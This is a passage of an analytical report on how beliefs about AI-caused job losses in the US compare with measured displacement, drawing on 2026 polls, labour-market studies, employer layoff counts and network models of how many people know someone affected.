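# How perceived harm from AI spreads beyond the people it affects

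## Actual harm, perceived harm and the gap between them

Perceived harm from AI is people's belief that it has taken or will take jobs, whether their own or someone else's. It became a political issue in the United States after 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT and companies began using similar software in their offices. Some of these companies have since cited AI when announcing layoffs. Economists can so far measure only a small effect on total employment, but the belief that AI destroys jobs is now common, and most people who hold it have not lost work themselves. Researchers who study voting, social networks and risk perception have long examined how a belief spreads from a few people to many.

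### What the surveys asked

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how AI would affect the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years. Of these, 71% said there would be fewer jobs, 5% said there would be more, 10% said AI would not make much difference and 14% were not sure.

The figure is much lower when surveys ask people about their own jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The polling company Gallup has asked this question for years. In the wording that Gallup (2023) published, interviewers asked only people with a full- or part-time job whether they worried about this happening "to you, personally, in the near future". The question was about technology in general and did not mention AI.

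According to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), a poll by Reuters and the research company Ipsos found that 53% of adults fear that they or someone they live with could lose a job because of AI, while 37% do not worry about it at all.

| Survey | Who answered | Whose jobs | Cause named | Time span | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | All adults | The country's | AI | 20 years | 71% expect fewer |
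| Reuters, June 2026 | All adults | One's own or a household member's | AI | None reported | 53% fear a loss |
| Saad, September 2026 | Workers | One's own | Technology | "Near future" in the 2023 wording | 27% worry |

The 44-point difference between 71% and 27% is not a share of any group, because the 71% is a share of all adults, including retired people and students, and the 27% is a share of people with jobs. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much the base matters. In February and March 2026, 29% of all adults in its survey said they were worried that AI could make them lose their job or some of their hours, which is close to Gallup's figure. But 30% of the sample had said they were not working, and when those people are excluded, the share who were worried rises to about 41%.

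The same person can also predict fewer jobs overall and expect to keep their own without contradiction, because "fewer jobs" could mean a few thousand fewer or fifty million fewer. If AI removed one job in twenty by 2046, everyone who answered "fewer" would be right, and so would the great majority of workers who expected to keep their own jobs.

The household figure is higher than the workers' figure partly because a household can include several workers. If people had a 27% chance of worrying about each job in their home, independently of the others, someone in a two-earner home would have a 47% chance of worrying about at least one. Real worries are not independent, so this is not an estimate, but it shows how asking about more people can produce a higher figure without more fear per job.

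People can also worry about things they think unlikely, such as house fires. In another Gallup survey, from February 2026, only 18% of workers thought it likely that technology would eliminate their role within five years (LatestLY, 2026).

Poll results differ even on whether AI will reduce jobs nationally. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, a higher figure than Pew's over a shorter period. Part of the reason may be that Pew offered "not sure" as an answer; among those who picked one of its other three answers, about 83% said fewer jobs. But CBS News (2026) listed no undecided respondents in its May poll, gave no time span, and found only 65% expecting a decrease. A ten-point difference between two polls is therefore poor evidence that opinion has changed. A rise within one pollster's series is better evidence,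 and both Pew's and Gallup's figures have risen, Pew's from 64% in 2024 and Gallup's from 73% in 2025.

These allowances do not fully explain the gap. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how the same people, in the same week of March 2026, answered questions about AI's effect on jobs in general and on their own. Seventy percent of adults thought AI was likely to decrease the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. Retired people do not account for the difference, because 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers also expected a decrease. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at the university, said people seem more ready to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it.

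Both worries are growing. In April 2025, Quinnipiac's national figure was 56% and its personal figure was 21%. The trend tables from Quinnipiac University (2026) go back further for the personal question, to 24% in May 2023. Concern about one's own job therefore hardly changed for two years, then rose nine points the following year.

### Actual, attributed and perceived harm

Displacement means losing a job, or missing out on one that an employer would have offered, because AI does the work. "Harm" from displacement can mean three different things, and one case is enough to distinguish them.

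In a hypothetical case, Ruth processes claims for an insurance company in Ohio. In March the company buys software that reads claims and drafts decisions. In June it lets Ruth go, and her manager tells her that AI has taken over the work.

Actual harm is displacement that would not have happened without AI. If the insurer lost its largest client in April and would have closed Ruth's team even without the software, AI caused no actual harm in her case, although she lost her job. If claims were coming in as fast as ever and the company would otherwise have kept her for years, the actual harm is one job. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had never bought the software, so any figure for actual harm is an estimate that depends on the estimator's assumptions about that case.

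Attributed harm is displacement that a worker, an employer or a journalist says AI caused, whether or not it did. Ruth's layoff is attributed harm in both versions of the story, because her manager blamed AI in both. Real cases are often less certain. Reuters interviewed a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey who had recently lost a job writing advocacy letters to government officials and suspected that AI had played a part. She may well be right, but her suspicion only makes the loss an attributed harm, and we would need other evidence to show that it was also an actual one. The same caution applies to totals based on workers' own accounts, such as the figure of about 3% of workers in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026).

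People can overlook harm that AI causes as well as blame it for harm it didn't cause. If one of Ruth's colleagues retires and the insurer never advertises the post because it has the software, a graduate who would have got that job keeps looking. AI has displaced her by the definition above, but she doesn't know it, and no employer or newspaper will report it.

Perceived harm is what people believe about how much displacement has happened or will happen, to themselves or to others. Ruth's brother may conclude that AI is displacing workers across the insurance industry, while his neighbor may think Ruth was unlucky in her employer. They have heard about the same layoff and live in the same labor market, so something other than the event must explain the difference. A similar difference appears in national surveys. Reuters reported that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans feared for a job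 in their household, although the fear varied little by age, gender or education.

### Whose prospects, and who hears from whom

Perceived harm to oneself and perceived harm to the country can lead to the same political opinion. Political scientists distinguish the two with terms from the study of economic voting. An egotropic (or, in the older term, "pocketbook") judgment is based on one's own economic prospects, while a sociotropic judgment is based on one's view of the national economy, whatever one's own situation. A translator who wants AI slowed down because she is getting fewer commissions is judging egotropically. A nurse who feels safe in his job but wants the same thing because he thinks the country is running out of work is judging sociotropically.

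In the Annenberg survey, 73% of people over 65 were not working, so most had no job for AI to take. Yet *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that 63% of this age group expect AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States. That is ten points below the figure for adults under 30 but still a majority, and few of them can be thinking of their own wages. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) described an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults in which people expected AI to make the economy grow without adding jobs. Someone who thinks this way could call the economy's prospects good and still worry about work.

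The other set of terms describes how news passes between people. A first-degree tie is someone a person knows directly. A second-degree tie is someone they don't know but can hear about through someone they do. Ruth is a first-degree tie for her brother and a second-degree tie for his colleagues, who have never met her. A weak tie is an acquaintance a person meets only now and then. A woman who sees Ruth only at choir every other week is both a weak tie and a first-degree tie, because "degree" counts the steps between two people and "weak" describes how close they are.

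What people ask of government can be divided into restriction and compensation. Restrictions limit or slow AI's development, use or infrastructure, for example by halting new data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Compensation helps the people AI displaces, through unemployment pay or retraining, for instance, without limiting the technology. Ruth might want either or both. Poll questions often don't distinguish between the two. The 74% of adults who told Quinnipiac University that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI could have had many different policies in mind. People may also want restrictions for reasons other than fears about jobs. Among people who opposed an AI data center in their own community, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason and 64% gave water use.

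### From one layoff to a political demand

The chain from a lost job to a demand for restriction starts when the insurer lets Ruth go. Her manager, or Ruth herself, then attributes the loss to AI. Many listeners will find that easy to believe, since 78% of adults told CBS News that AI companies are trying to get human workers replaced. If Ruth tells thirty people and each of them tells five others who had not heard, 180 people know of one lost job, so the share of people who know of someone displaced can be far larger than the share displaced. News coverage may pick up the story at this point, or may have started it if the company announced the cuts to its investors before it told Ruth. Retelling, news coverage and the response of institutions can make a risk seem larger than it first did, which researchers call social amplification, or smaller, which they call attenuation. A listener then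 draws a conclusion about herself ("they use that software where I work") or about the country ("there will be nothing left for my children"). Some listeners then make a political demand, which may be for restriction, compensation or something else.

Any of these links can fail. Ruth may be embarrassed and tell nobody. Her brother's colleagues may hear the story, feel sorry for her and think no more about it. A person can also join the chain halfway, by reading a forecast of mass unemployment without knowing anyone who has been laid off. Each link in the outline is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

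### Why a gap is not by itself an error

A small measured effect on employment does not by itself show that a figure like 71% reflects a public mistake, though sometimes it may. If people believe that AI has already eliminated a tenth of the country's jobs and it has eliminated far fewer, their perception overstates the harm. Retelling is one possible reason, because Ruth's 180 listeners may each count her as a separate sign of what is happening, even though they all heard about the same person.

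Perceived harm can also fall short of actual harm, as it did for the graduate who never saw the advertisement. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July 2026, and one in five said that AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Some of the people who used to do those tasks could be further examples. Epoch AI pointed out that replacing a person at one task does not necessarily displace the person, and it may change very little for a coworker with plenty of other duties. A contractor who relied on that task for income is worse off, but may not know that AI is the reason the work stopped.

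The Pew question is about the future, so employment levels in 2026 can't show that a belief about 2046 is false. The belief may turn out to be an exaggeration or an accurate early forecast. McClain and Park noted that many experts warn that AI threatens jobs, while others argue that it creates them. People who expect job losses may be reasoning from what they have seen the software do, without believing that the losses have already happened.

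Worry about one's own job is even harder to judge as right or wrong. A claims processor who thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of losing her job to software has good reason to worry, particularly if she has a mortgage. If ten workers like her worry and one loses her job, the other nine still had good reason to worry.

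## How many jobs AI has cost, and how layoffs come to be blamed on it

By the usual measures, few Americans were losing jobs in late 2026. According to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026), 181,000 people made a first claim for unemployment benefits in one week of November, the lowest number since 1969. Unemployment was 4%, though payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month.

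Totals like these can't show how much harm AI has done, because new jobs elsewhere can hide the ones it has taken. Economists therefore compare occupations by exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do, estimated from its tasks. Highly exposed occupations have not necessarily lost jobs, but if AI is displacing people, the losses should show up there first.

### Fear and job loss in exposed occupations

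Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, compared what workers expect with what has happened to their occupations. They surveyed about 25,100 US workers in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. They asked respondents to estimate the probability that they would lose their job within two years because of generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. The average answer was 20%.

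Workers who didn't use AI on the job were asked this question only in the March 2026 wave. In the four waves before it, only people who used generative AI at work saw the question, and the first wave didn't include it. Users gave an average of 25% and non-users 18%.

These averages don't describe a typical worker. Among non-users, 53% put their risk of losing their job to software below 5%. The group's average was 18%, so the other 47% must have averaged at least 33%.

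Hartley and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences to test whether occupations exposed to AI were losing jobs. Suppose that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, job postings for bookkeepers fell by 12% and postings for roofers fell by 9%. High interest rates or a slowing economy could have reduced both. The method uses the roofers' 9% as an estimate of how far bookkeeper postings would have fallen without AI, and attributes only the remaining three percentage points to AI.

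The study did this for 85 groups of occupations at once, using each group's exposure score as a "dose" of AI. In simplified form, the equation is:

outcome = occupation effect + month effect + β × (exposure × after November 2022) + error

The occupation effect accounts for lasting differences, such as higher turnover among cooks than among lawyers. The month effect accounts for whatever happened to all occupations at the same time. β is the remaining extra change in more exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared. It measures AI's effect only if more and less exposed occupations would otherwise have followed the same trend. Layoffs in the two groups moved alike before the release, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it.

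Hartley and colleagues also expressed the results in terms of the share of workers in an occupation who use AI. They used the share predicted by the exposure score rather than the actual share, because a company that is already cutting costs may push its staff to use AI, which would make AI look like the cause of cuts that were coming anyway.

For every ten-point increase in an occupation's predicted use of AI, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations. The share of workers becoming unemployed each month, normally about 1.1%, rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the estimate for people leaving the labor force was even smaller.

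Hartley and colleagues concluded that the data rule out anything close to the displacement people fear. The data rule out a collapse, but not a fairly serious effect. The confidence interval for unemployment extends to a rise of about 0.37 points, which would mean a third more people losing work each month in an occupation with ten points more AI use. The method would also miss any harm that fell equally on all occupations, because the month effect would absorb it.

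The result was different when the researchers replaced their exposure score with one from the AI company Anthropic. Postings then fell by 11% for every ten points of predicted use, a statistically significant drop. The researchers gave this result little weight because Anthropic based its score largely on how people actually use AI, which brings back the problem of companies that were already cutting costs. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the 11% figure is wrong.

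The postings data end in February 2025 and the layoff data in November 2025, so neither covers the period that workers surveyed in March 2026 were predicting, which ran to March 2028. Hartley and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether workers were forecasting correctly or misreading their own experience with AI.

### Fear of AI and fear of losing a job for any reason

Hartley and colleagues wrote that fear of AI rivals workers' fear of losing a job from all causes combined. But their question about AI covered two years, while the job-loss expectations they compared it with covered one year.

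A fairer comparison uses the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's March 2026 survey, which asked people about the next 12 months. On average, they put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 14.4% (*Short-Term Inflation Expectations Increase as Gas Price Growth Expectations Spike*, 2026). If every worker faced that chance in each of two years, the chance of losing a job at least once would be 1 − 0.856², or about 27%. The real two-year figure would be somewhat lower, because people in insecure jobs would account for much of the risk in both years.

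So fear of AI is probably smaller than fear of job loss from all causes, but it would still make up three quarters of the total or more, which is hard to believe. Hartley and colleagues reported that in 2024 workers expected a 13% chance of losing their job within a year, and that the actual rate was about 16%. Workers' overall expectations were roughly right at a time when AI can have accounted for little of the risk. For AI to make up three quarters of the total two years later, people would have to think that the risk from other causes, such as recessions, closures and bad bosses, had fallen sharply.

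More likely, the two answers are inconsistent. People may rate a danger higher when a question names it than when they think about job loss in general. The surveys also used different samples. And if people saw AI as adding to the existing risks, the general figure should have been rising, but the New York Fed (2026) reported that it had slipped to 13.8% by August 2026. The 20% figure is useful for comparing groups of workers, but it probably overstates how likely workers really think they are to lose their jobs.

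### Fear that comes from using the software

One result in the study is evidence against the idea that people pick up their fear of AI from others. Among workers who used AI on the job, the estimated chance of losing their own job to it was 3.2 percentage points higher for each additional ten hours of use per week. This held when the researchers compared people within the same broad occupational group and adjusted for age, gender, race and education.

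Fear also varied with what people used AI for. Hartley and colleagues split users into a more fearful and a less fearful half. In the more fearful half, 17% used AI for programming, compared with 13% in the other half, and 34% used it for writing, compared with 49%. They suggested that someone who uses AI to polish a draft sees it as help, while someone who watches it write working code sees it doing the central part of the job.

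On this account, a programmer can become afraid by using the software and drawing her own conclusion from what it can do, even if none of her friends have been laid off and she hasn't read about layoffs in the news. If most fear arose this way, retelling stories like Ruth's would matter much less, and fear would spread about as fast as the software did.

The effect is too small to explain most of the fear. The median user spent five hours a week with AI, which corresponds to only 1.6 points more fear than someone who barely used it. People who didn't use AI at work still put their risk at 18%. Some will have tried ChatGPT at home, and others may have heard about AI from colleagues, relatives or the news.

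It is also uncertain whether using AI more makes workers more afraid. A worker who already fears for her job may practice with AI for hours to keep up, and a company that pushes its staff to use AI may also hint at layoffs. Hartley and colleagues did not compare hours of use with what workers had heard from other people, so their result can't show which matters more. Experience could make some users more afraid than others, while hearsay could account for much of the fear among everyone else.

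### Young workers whom nobody hired

The best evidence that AI has already reduced employment concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for other employers. Their sample covered between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, through June 2026.

They found no sign of widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. This left young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Older workers showed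 no comparable gap.

The 19% compares young people's employment in exposed occupations with their employment in other occupations, so it is not the share of young people whom AI has put out of work. Suppose 100 young people would have worked in each group, but ten of those in exposed occupations took jobs in the other group instead. The numbers would be 90 and 110, and the same calculation would give a shortfall of 18% with nobody unemployed. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was only about 2% lower than in November 2022, though employment in every older age group had grown over the same period.

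It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. The losses were largest where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to assist with them, as one would expect if AI were responsible, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues called these "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

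These findings are compatible with those of Hartley and colleagues. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they laid more off, and a study of layoffs can't detect a drop in hiring. Their job-posting data could have shown the change, but those data covered openings for workers of all ages and ended 16 months earlier.

If AI caused these missed hires, most of the people affected, like the graduate Ruth's insurer didn't hire, will never know. One of them may suspect AI after fifty rejections, but she could easily be wrong about any single rejection.

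### The losses that Goldman Sachs expects

Economists at Goldman Sachs think most of the job displacement from AI is still to come. In their outlook for 2027, reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), they acknowledged that layoffs had stayed historically low despite fears at the start of 2026. They expected one more year of little hiring and little firing before AI began to have a larger effect.

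Their reasoning is based on how companies behave in recessions. When business is good, a company can leave its staffing alone even if software could do some of the work. When sales fall, it has to cut costs, and the jobs software can do are the easiest to eliminate. Routine work, such as clerical jobs and operating machines, fell as a share of US employment in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and the lost share never recovered. Joseph Briggs, one of the bank's economists, estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition.

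Even this forecast is much milder than that of workers, who on average put the chance at 20% within two years. That is more than twice Briggs's upper figure, which covers a period with no fixed end. The bank did not predict a recession in 2027 either, so its theory may go untested for some time. Skeptics include Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, who argues that as AI takes over the core tasks of office work, the checking and supervision of those tasks grows.

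Goldman's current estimates of job losses from AI are small. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Lichtenberg reported that the bank estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. Over a year that would be 132,000 jobs, or fewer than one in a thousand of all US payroll jobs. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centers had risen 319,000 above the normal trend since 2022, according to the same article. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and they are little help to office workers such as claims processors.

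### Counting what employers say

The best-known figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it publishes a count of the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reported that employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026 and 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year. The 2026 cuts make up about two thirds of the 214,218 that the firm has counted as attributed to AI since 2023.

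| Period | Announced cuts citing AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

The share of announced job cuts attributed to AI quadrupled partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in total so far in 2026, down 41% from the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

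The monthly figures vary far more than the use of AI could. November's figure was sixteen times October's. A few large announcements can move the whole count. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said in November that by 2030 it would cut 20% to 30% of the staff who make and deliver its products, and gave AI as one reason. Blumenfeld reported that makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts that month and that Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble may well account for most of both figures. Many of the people in those jobs will keep them for years, and CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, cautions investors that the Challenger count does not separate out cuts planned for the short term.

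All of these are attributed harm, because the firm records what employers say and does not check whether AI was the cause. But it has sometimes blurred the difference. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) moved within two sentences from cuts for which employers had "cited" AI to cuts for which AI "is responsible". Goldman's economists reached a similar total, 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, but they too counted announcements in which companies named AI. The agreement therefore shows that both counted carefully, but not that AI caused the cuts.

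### Why employers name AI too often or too seldom

A company sounds better run if it says it needs fewer people for the same work because of AI than if it says its sales are falling or it hired too many people three years ago. Investors are listening for the AI explanation. Lichtenberg reported that, of the information technology companies in a broad US stock index that had published third-quarter results, more than half discussed AI and labor together on their calls with investors.

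Some explanations that blame layoffs on AI are too vague to test. The trade publication Human Resources Director observed in *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that if a company can't say which work its plan changes, the plan looks much like ordinary cost cutting. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data company Lightcast, told the publication that claims of AI replacing workers in large numbers did not match the labor data.

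An employer can also mislead people when it truthfully gives AI as the reason for layoffs. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that the money for certain roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the roles. If an insurer lays off 50 people to pay for AI computing equipment, AI is the reason they lost their jobs, but no software is doing their work. This is not displacement as defined here, but anyone who hears that the insurer cut 50 jobs "because of AI" will probably assume that software replaced the workers.

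Other employers have reasons to keep quiet. Blaming layoffs on AI can anger customers and frighten the remaining staff, whom the company may need to make the software work. Unless the law requires disclosure, a company can call the layoffs a "restructuring". The count fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, either because employers were replacing fewer people or perhaps only because they were talking about it less.

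Whatever employers' motives, a count of announced layoffs leaves out hiring freezes, openings that companies never post, and teams that shrink as people leave, as Lichtenberg pointed out. This is the largest omission, and the ADP data suggest that AI has had most of its effect there. Employers may therefore exaggerate AI's role in layoffs while saying nothing about its role in hiring. The two errors don't cancel out, because they concern different people and only the layoffs make news.

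### How a few mistaken workers could outnumber the announced cuts

Workers also form their own explanations for layoffs, usually knowing less than their employers. In Ruth's place, many people would blame the new software even if no manager had mentioned it. Blaming AI may also be less painful than wondering whether their work was poor. But a worker whom AI did replace may hear only about a reorganization and never suspect AI.

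Even a low rate of false blame would produce many cases, because so many people lose jobs in an ordinary year. The Labor Department counted 1.6 million layoffs in September 2026, according to Lichtenberg, or about 19 million a year at that rate. The count includes people dismissed for poor performance. If 2% of these people wrongly blamed AI, there would be about 384,000 false attributions a year. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, a number that a false-blame rate of 0.8% would match.

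The Challenger count covers only a small share of layoffs. The 692,510 cuts announced through November equal about 4% of the layoffs that would occur in eleven months at September's rate. Employers cited AI for 21% of those announced cuts, but that share can't be applied to all layoffs.

The 2% is an assumption, chosen to show how the arithmetic works. If we also assume that AI causes one layoff in 200, or 96,000 a year, and that all of those workers know it, then adding 2% of the remaining layoffs gives about 478,000 people who say that AI took their job. Four out of five of them would be wrong. None of them would need to be lying, and their friends would have no easy way of telling which ones were right.

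## How many people know someone who lost a job to AI

In Axios' *Youth poll*, 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said that they or someone they know had lost a job because of AI. The polling company Generation Lab surveyed 1,075 adults in that age group between July 29 and August 4, 2026, with a margin of error of three points.

The respondents were reporting job losses that were attributed to AI. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, said that young people were unhappy about almost everything and that AI was an easy thing to blame. Axios also noted that research puts the actual share of job losses from AI below 27%. But that share would be below 27% even if every respondent was right, because many people can know about the same layoff, as they did about Ruth's.

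### The 3% who say it happened to them

In the same week, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,250 employed US adults about their own jobs for Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, roughly as many were unsure, and 95% said they had not. *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* (Dixon, 2026) describes the results, which are the source of the 3% figure in Fortune.

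Axios reported that 27% of its young respondents had either lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. If 3% had lost one themselves, as in Dixon's survey, the other 24% only knew someone who had.

The 3% figure is rough because it represents only about 38 people, and chance alone could move it by a percentage point either way. YouGov also draws its samples from people who chose to join its panel, and they may differ from other workers.

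The survey covered only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. Including them may not change the result much. Unemployment was 4.1% at the time, and even if a quarter of the unemployed blamed AI for losing their jobs, the share of workers and unemployed people combined who did so would be only about 4%. Counting people who blamed AI and had stopped looking for work would raise that share.

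Three percent of US payroll jobs would be almost five million, more than twenty times the job cuts that employers have announced and blamed on AI since 2023. Employers announce only a small fraction of their layoffs, so the workers could still be right, but much of the difference could come from workers mistakenly blaming AI.

### Why one poll result fits two very different situations

Suppose a share p of people have lost a job to AI, or say they have, and that each respondent would hear about it if it happened to any of k people. The chance that one of those people has not lost a job to AI is 1 − p. If the losses are independent of each other, the chance that none of the k people has lost one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The share of respondents who know at least one affected person is therefore:

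share who know someone = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The share is about 24% if p is 3% and k is 9 (1 − 0.97⁹), and about 26% if p is 0.1% and k is 300 (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). The poll also counted respondents who had lost a job themselves, which adds one person to each circle. With that change, both results are 26%, within the margin of error of the 27% Axios reported.

The two cases give nearly the same answer because, when p is small, the result depends almost entirely on p multiplied by k, which is 0.27 in one case and 0.3 in the other. But the harm is thirty times as common in the first case as in the second. The poll alone can't show whether people are hearing about a common harm in a small circle or a rare one in a large circle.

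Both values of p are plausible. Dixon's survey gives 3%, while the job cuts that employers have announced and blamed on AI total just over 0.1% of payroll jobs. It would help to know k.

### How many people an American knows

Few people could list everyone they know, so researchers estimate the number indirectly. They ask how many people a respondent knows in a group of known size, then scale up the answer. In *How Many People Do You Know?*, McCormick, Salganik and Zheng gave the example of a respondent who knows three women who had a baby in the past year. If 3.6 million women in a country of 300 million had one, the respondent knows about one in every 1.2 million of them. If the respondent knows the same fraction of the whole population, that comes to about 250 people. Averaging over many groups makes the estimate more precise.

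Estimates of how many people someone knows depend heavily on the method. Zheng, Salganik and Gelman (2006), in *How Many People Do You Know in Prison?*, estimated that Americans know 750 people on average. An earlier analysis of the same 1,370 interviews had put the average at 290. McCormick and colleagues reanalyzed those interviews, adjusting for people's tendency to know others of their own age and sex, and estimated an average of 611 and a median of 472. Pew Research Center put the average at 634. In the Netherlands, Völker, Hofstra and colleagues (2025), in *Who's in your extended network?*, found an average of 518. *Size estimation of key populations and ‘bridge populations’*, a Ukrainian study, put it at 239.

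In the American interviews, respondents counted as knowing someone if each knew the other by sight or name, the respondent could contact the person, and they had been in touch within two years. Most people known in this sense are weak ties, like the woman who sees Ruth only at choir. Narrower definitions give much smaller numbers. Pew Research Center (2006) reported a median of 15 "core ties", people with whom someone is very close, such as those they turn to about important matters. In Verasight's *More Americans report two or three close friends than any other number* (2024), 42% of adults said they had two or three close friends, and 10% had seven or more.

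A circle of nine people is larger than most people's group of close friends but smaller than the typical group of core ties. A circle of 300 is about half the people an average American knows. Respondents who took "someone they know" to mean a close friend were answering a different question from those who took it to mean any acquaintance.

A respondent may also know someone without hearing that they were laid off, or why. Researchers call this a transmission error. The choir acquaintance may not know that Ruth lost her job, or may know but never hear about the software. The k in the formula is the number of people whose job loss, and its supposed cause, the respondent would hear about.

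This makes the 3% hard to take at face value. Suppose half of an average American's 611 acquaintances have worked since 2023 and 3% of those lost a job to AI. The average person would then know nine of them. If people heard about every case, and the cases were spread evenly, almost everybody would have told the pollster that they knew someone. If the 3% is right, either few people hear about most of these job losses, or respondents were thinking only of people close to them, or some people know many who lost jobs while most know none. The last possibility would violate one of the formula's assumptions.

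### When the losses fall in the same places

The formula assumes that one acquaintance's layoff makes another's no more likely, but real layoffs often affect a whole team or office. If an insurer lays off 50 people in 50 different cities, and 300 acquaintances hear about each layoff, about 15,000 people will know someone who lost a job. If the same 50 people all worked at one office in a small town, they would share many neighbors and former colleagues. Perhaps only 5,000 people would know anyone affected, though each of them would know three on average.

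Zheng and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. Their respondents, interviewed in 1998 and 1999, knew an average of 1.0 men in prison. Only 30% knew at least one, compared with the about 63% expected if prisoners' acquaintances were spread at random. Almost 3% knew ten or more.

The researchers measured clustering with a number called overdispersion, written ω. Among people with equally large networks, ω is the variance in how many members of a group they know, divided by the average. It equals 1 when the group is spread at random and rises as its members cluster. In their model, if people know m members of the group on average, the share who know none is ω^(−m/(ω−1)). The answers about prisoners, which had an average of 1.0 and a variance of 8.0, allow a rough check. With m = 1 and ω = 8, the formula gives 74% who know no prisoner, close to the actual 70%.

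The same formula shows what clustering could do to the Axios result. The table assumes that each person would hear about 300 others.

| Overdispersion (ω) | A group with about this value | Share who know someone if 0.1% lost a job to AI | Share who must have lost a job for 24% to know someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twins | 26% | 0.09% |
| 3 | People with diabetes | 15% | 0.17% |
| 10 | Homeless people | 7% | 0.36% |

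If AI layoffs cluster as strongly as homelessness, a poll result of 24% would mean about four times as many lost jobs as it would if the layoffs were spread at random. They probably cluster less than homelessness, since office workers live in every city, but more than twins, since employers tend to cut particular kinds of work and people tend to know others like themselves. Völker and colleagues found that even wide circles of acquaintances are segregated by education, so a claims processor is likely to know more people in similar office jobs than a roofer does.

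### Acquaintances who know more people than you do

The formula also uses the same k for everyone, although some people know far more people than others. Zheng and colleagues estimated that 90% of Americans know between 250 and 1,710 people.

Unequal network sizes lower the share of people who know someone affected, because each additional acquaintance raises a person's chance of knowing someone by less than the one before. If p is 0.1% and two people would each hear of a job loss among 300 acquaintances, each has a 26% chance of knowing someone affected. If one has 50 such acquaintances and the other has 550, their chances are 5% and 42%, an average of just under 24%. Applying the spread of network sizes that McCormick and colleagues found to an average of 300 also gives about 24%. Unequal networks therefore matter much less than clustering, provided that well-connected people are no more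 likely than others to lose their jobs.

If people with many friends are more likely than others to lose a job to AI, the share of people who know someone who lost one changes. This is because of the friendship paradox, described by the sociologist Scott Feld in 1991, which is the finding that people's friends have more friends than they do, on average. Lee and Jo (2026) explained in *Friendship paradoxes in networks* that it arises because people with many friends appear on many other people's lists of friends. Suppose Ana is friends with Ben, Cara and Dev, who aren't friends with each other. The four have 3, 1, 1 and 1 friends, an average of 1.5. If each of them lists their friends, Ana appears three times and the others once each. The friend counts for those six entries are 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 2.

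Feld's general result is:

average number of friends that friends have = mean + variance ÷ mean

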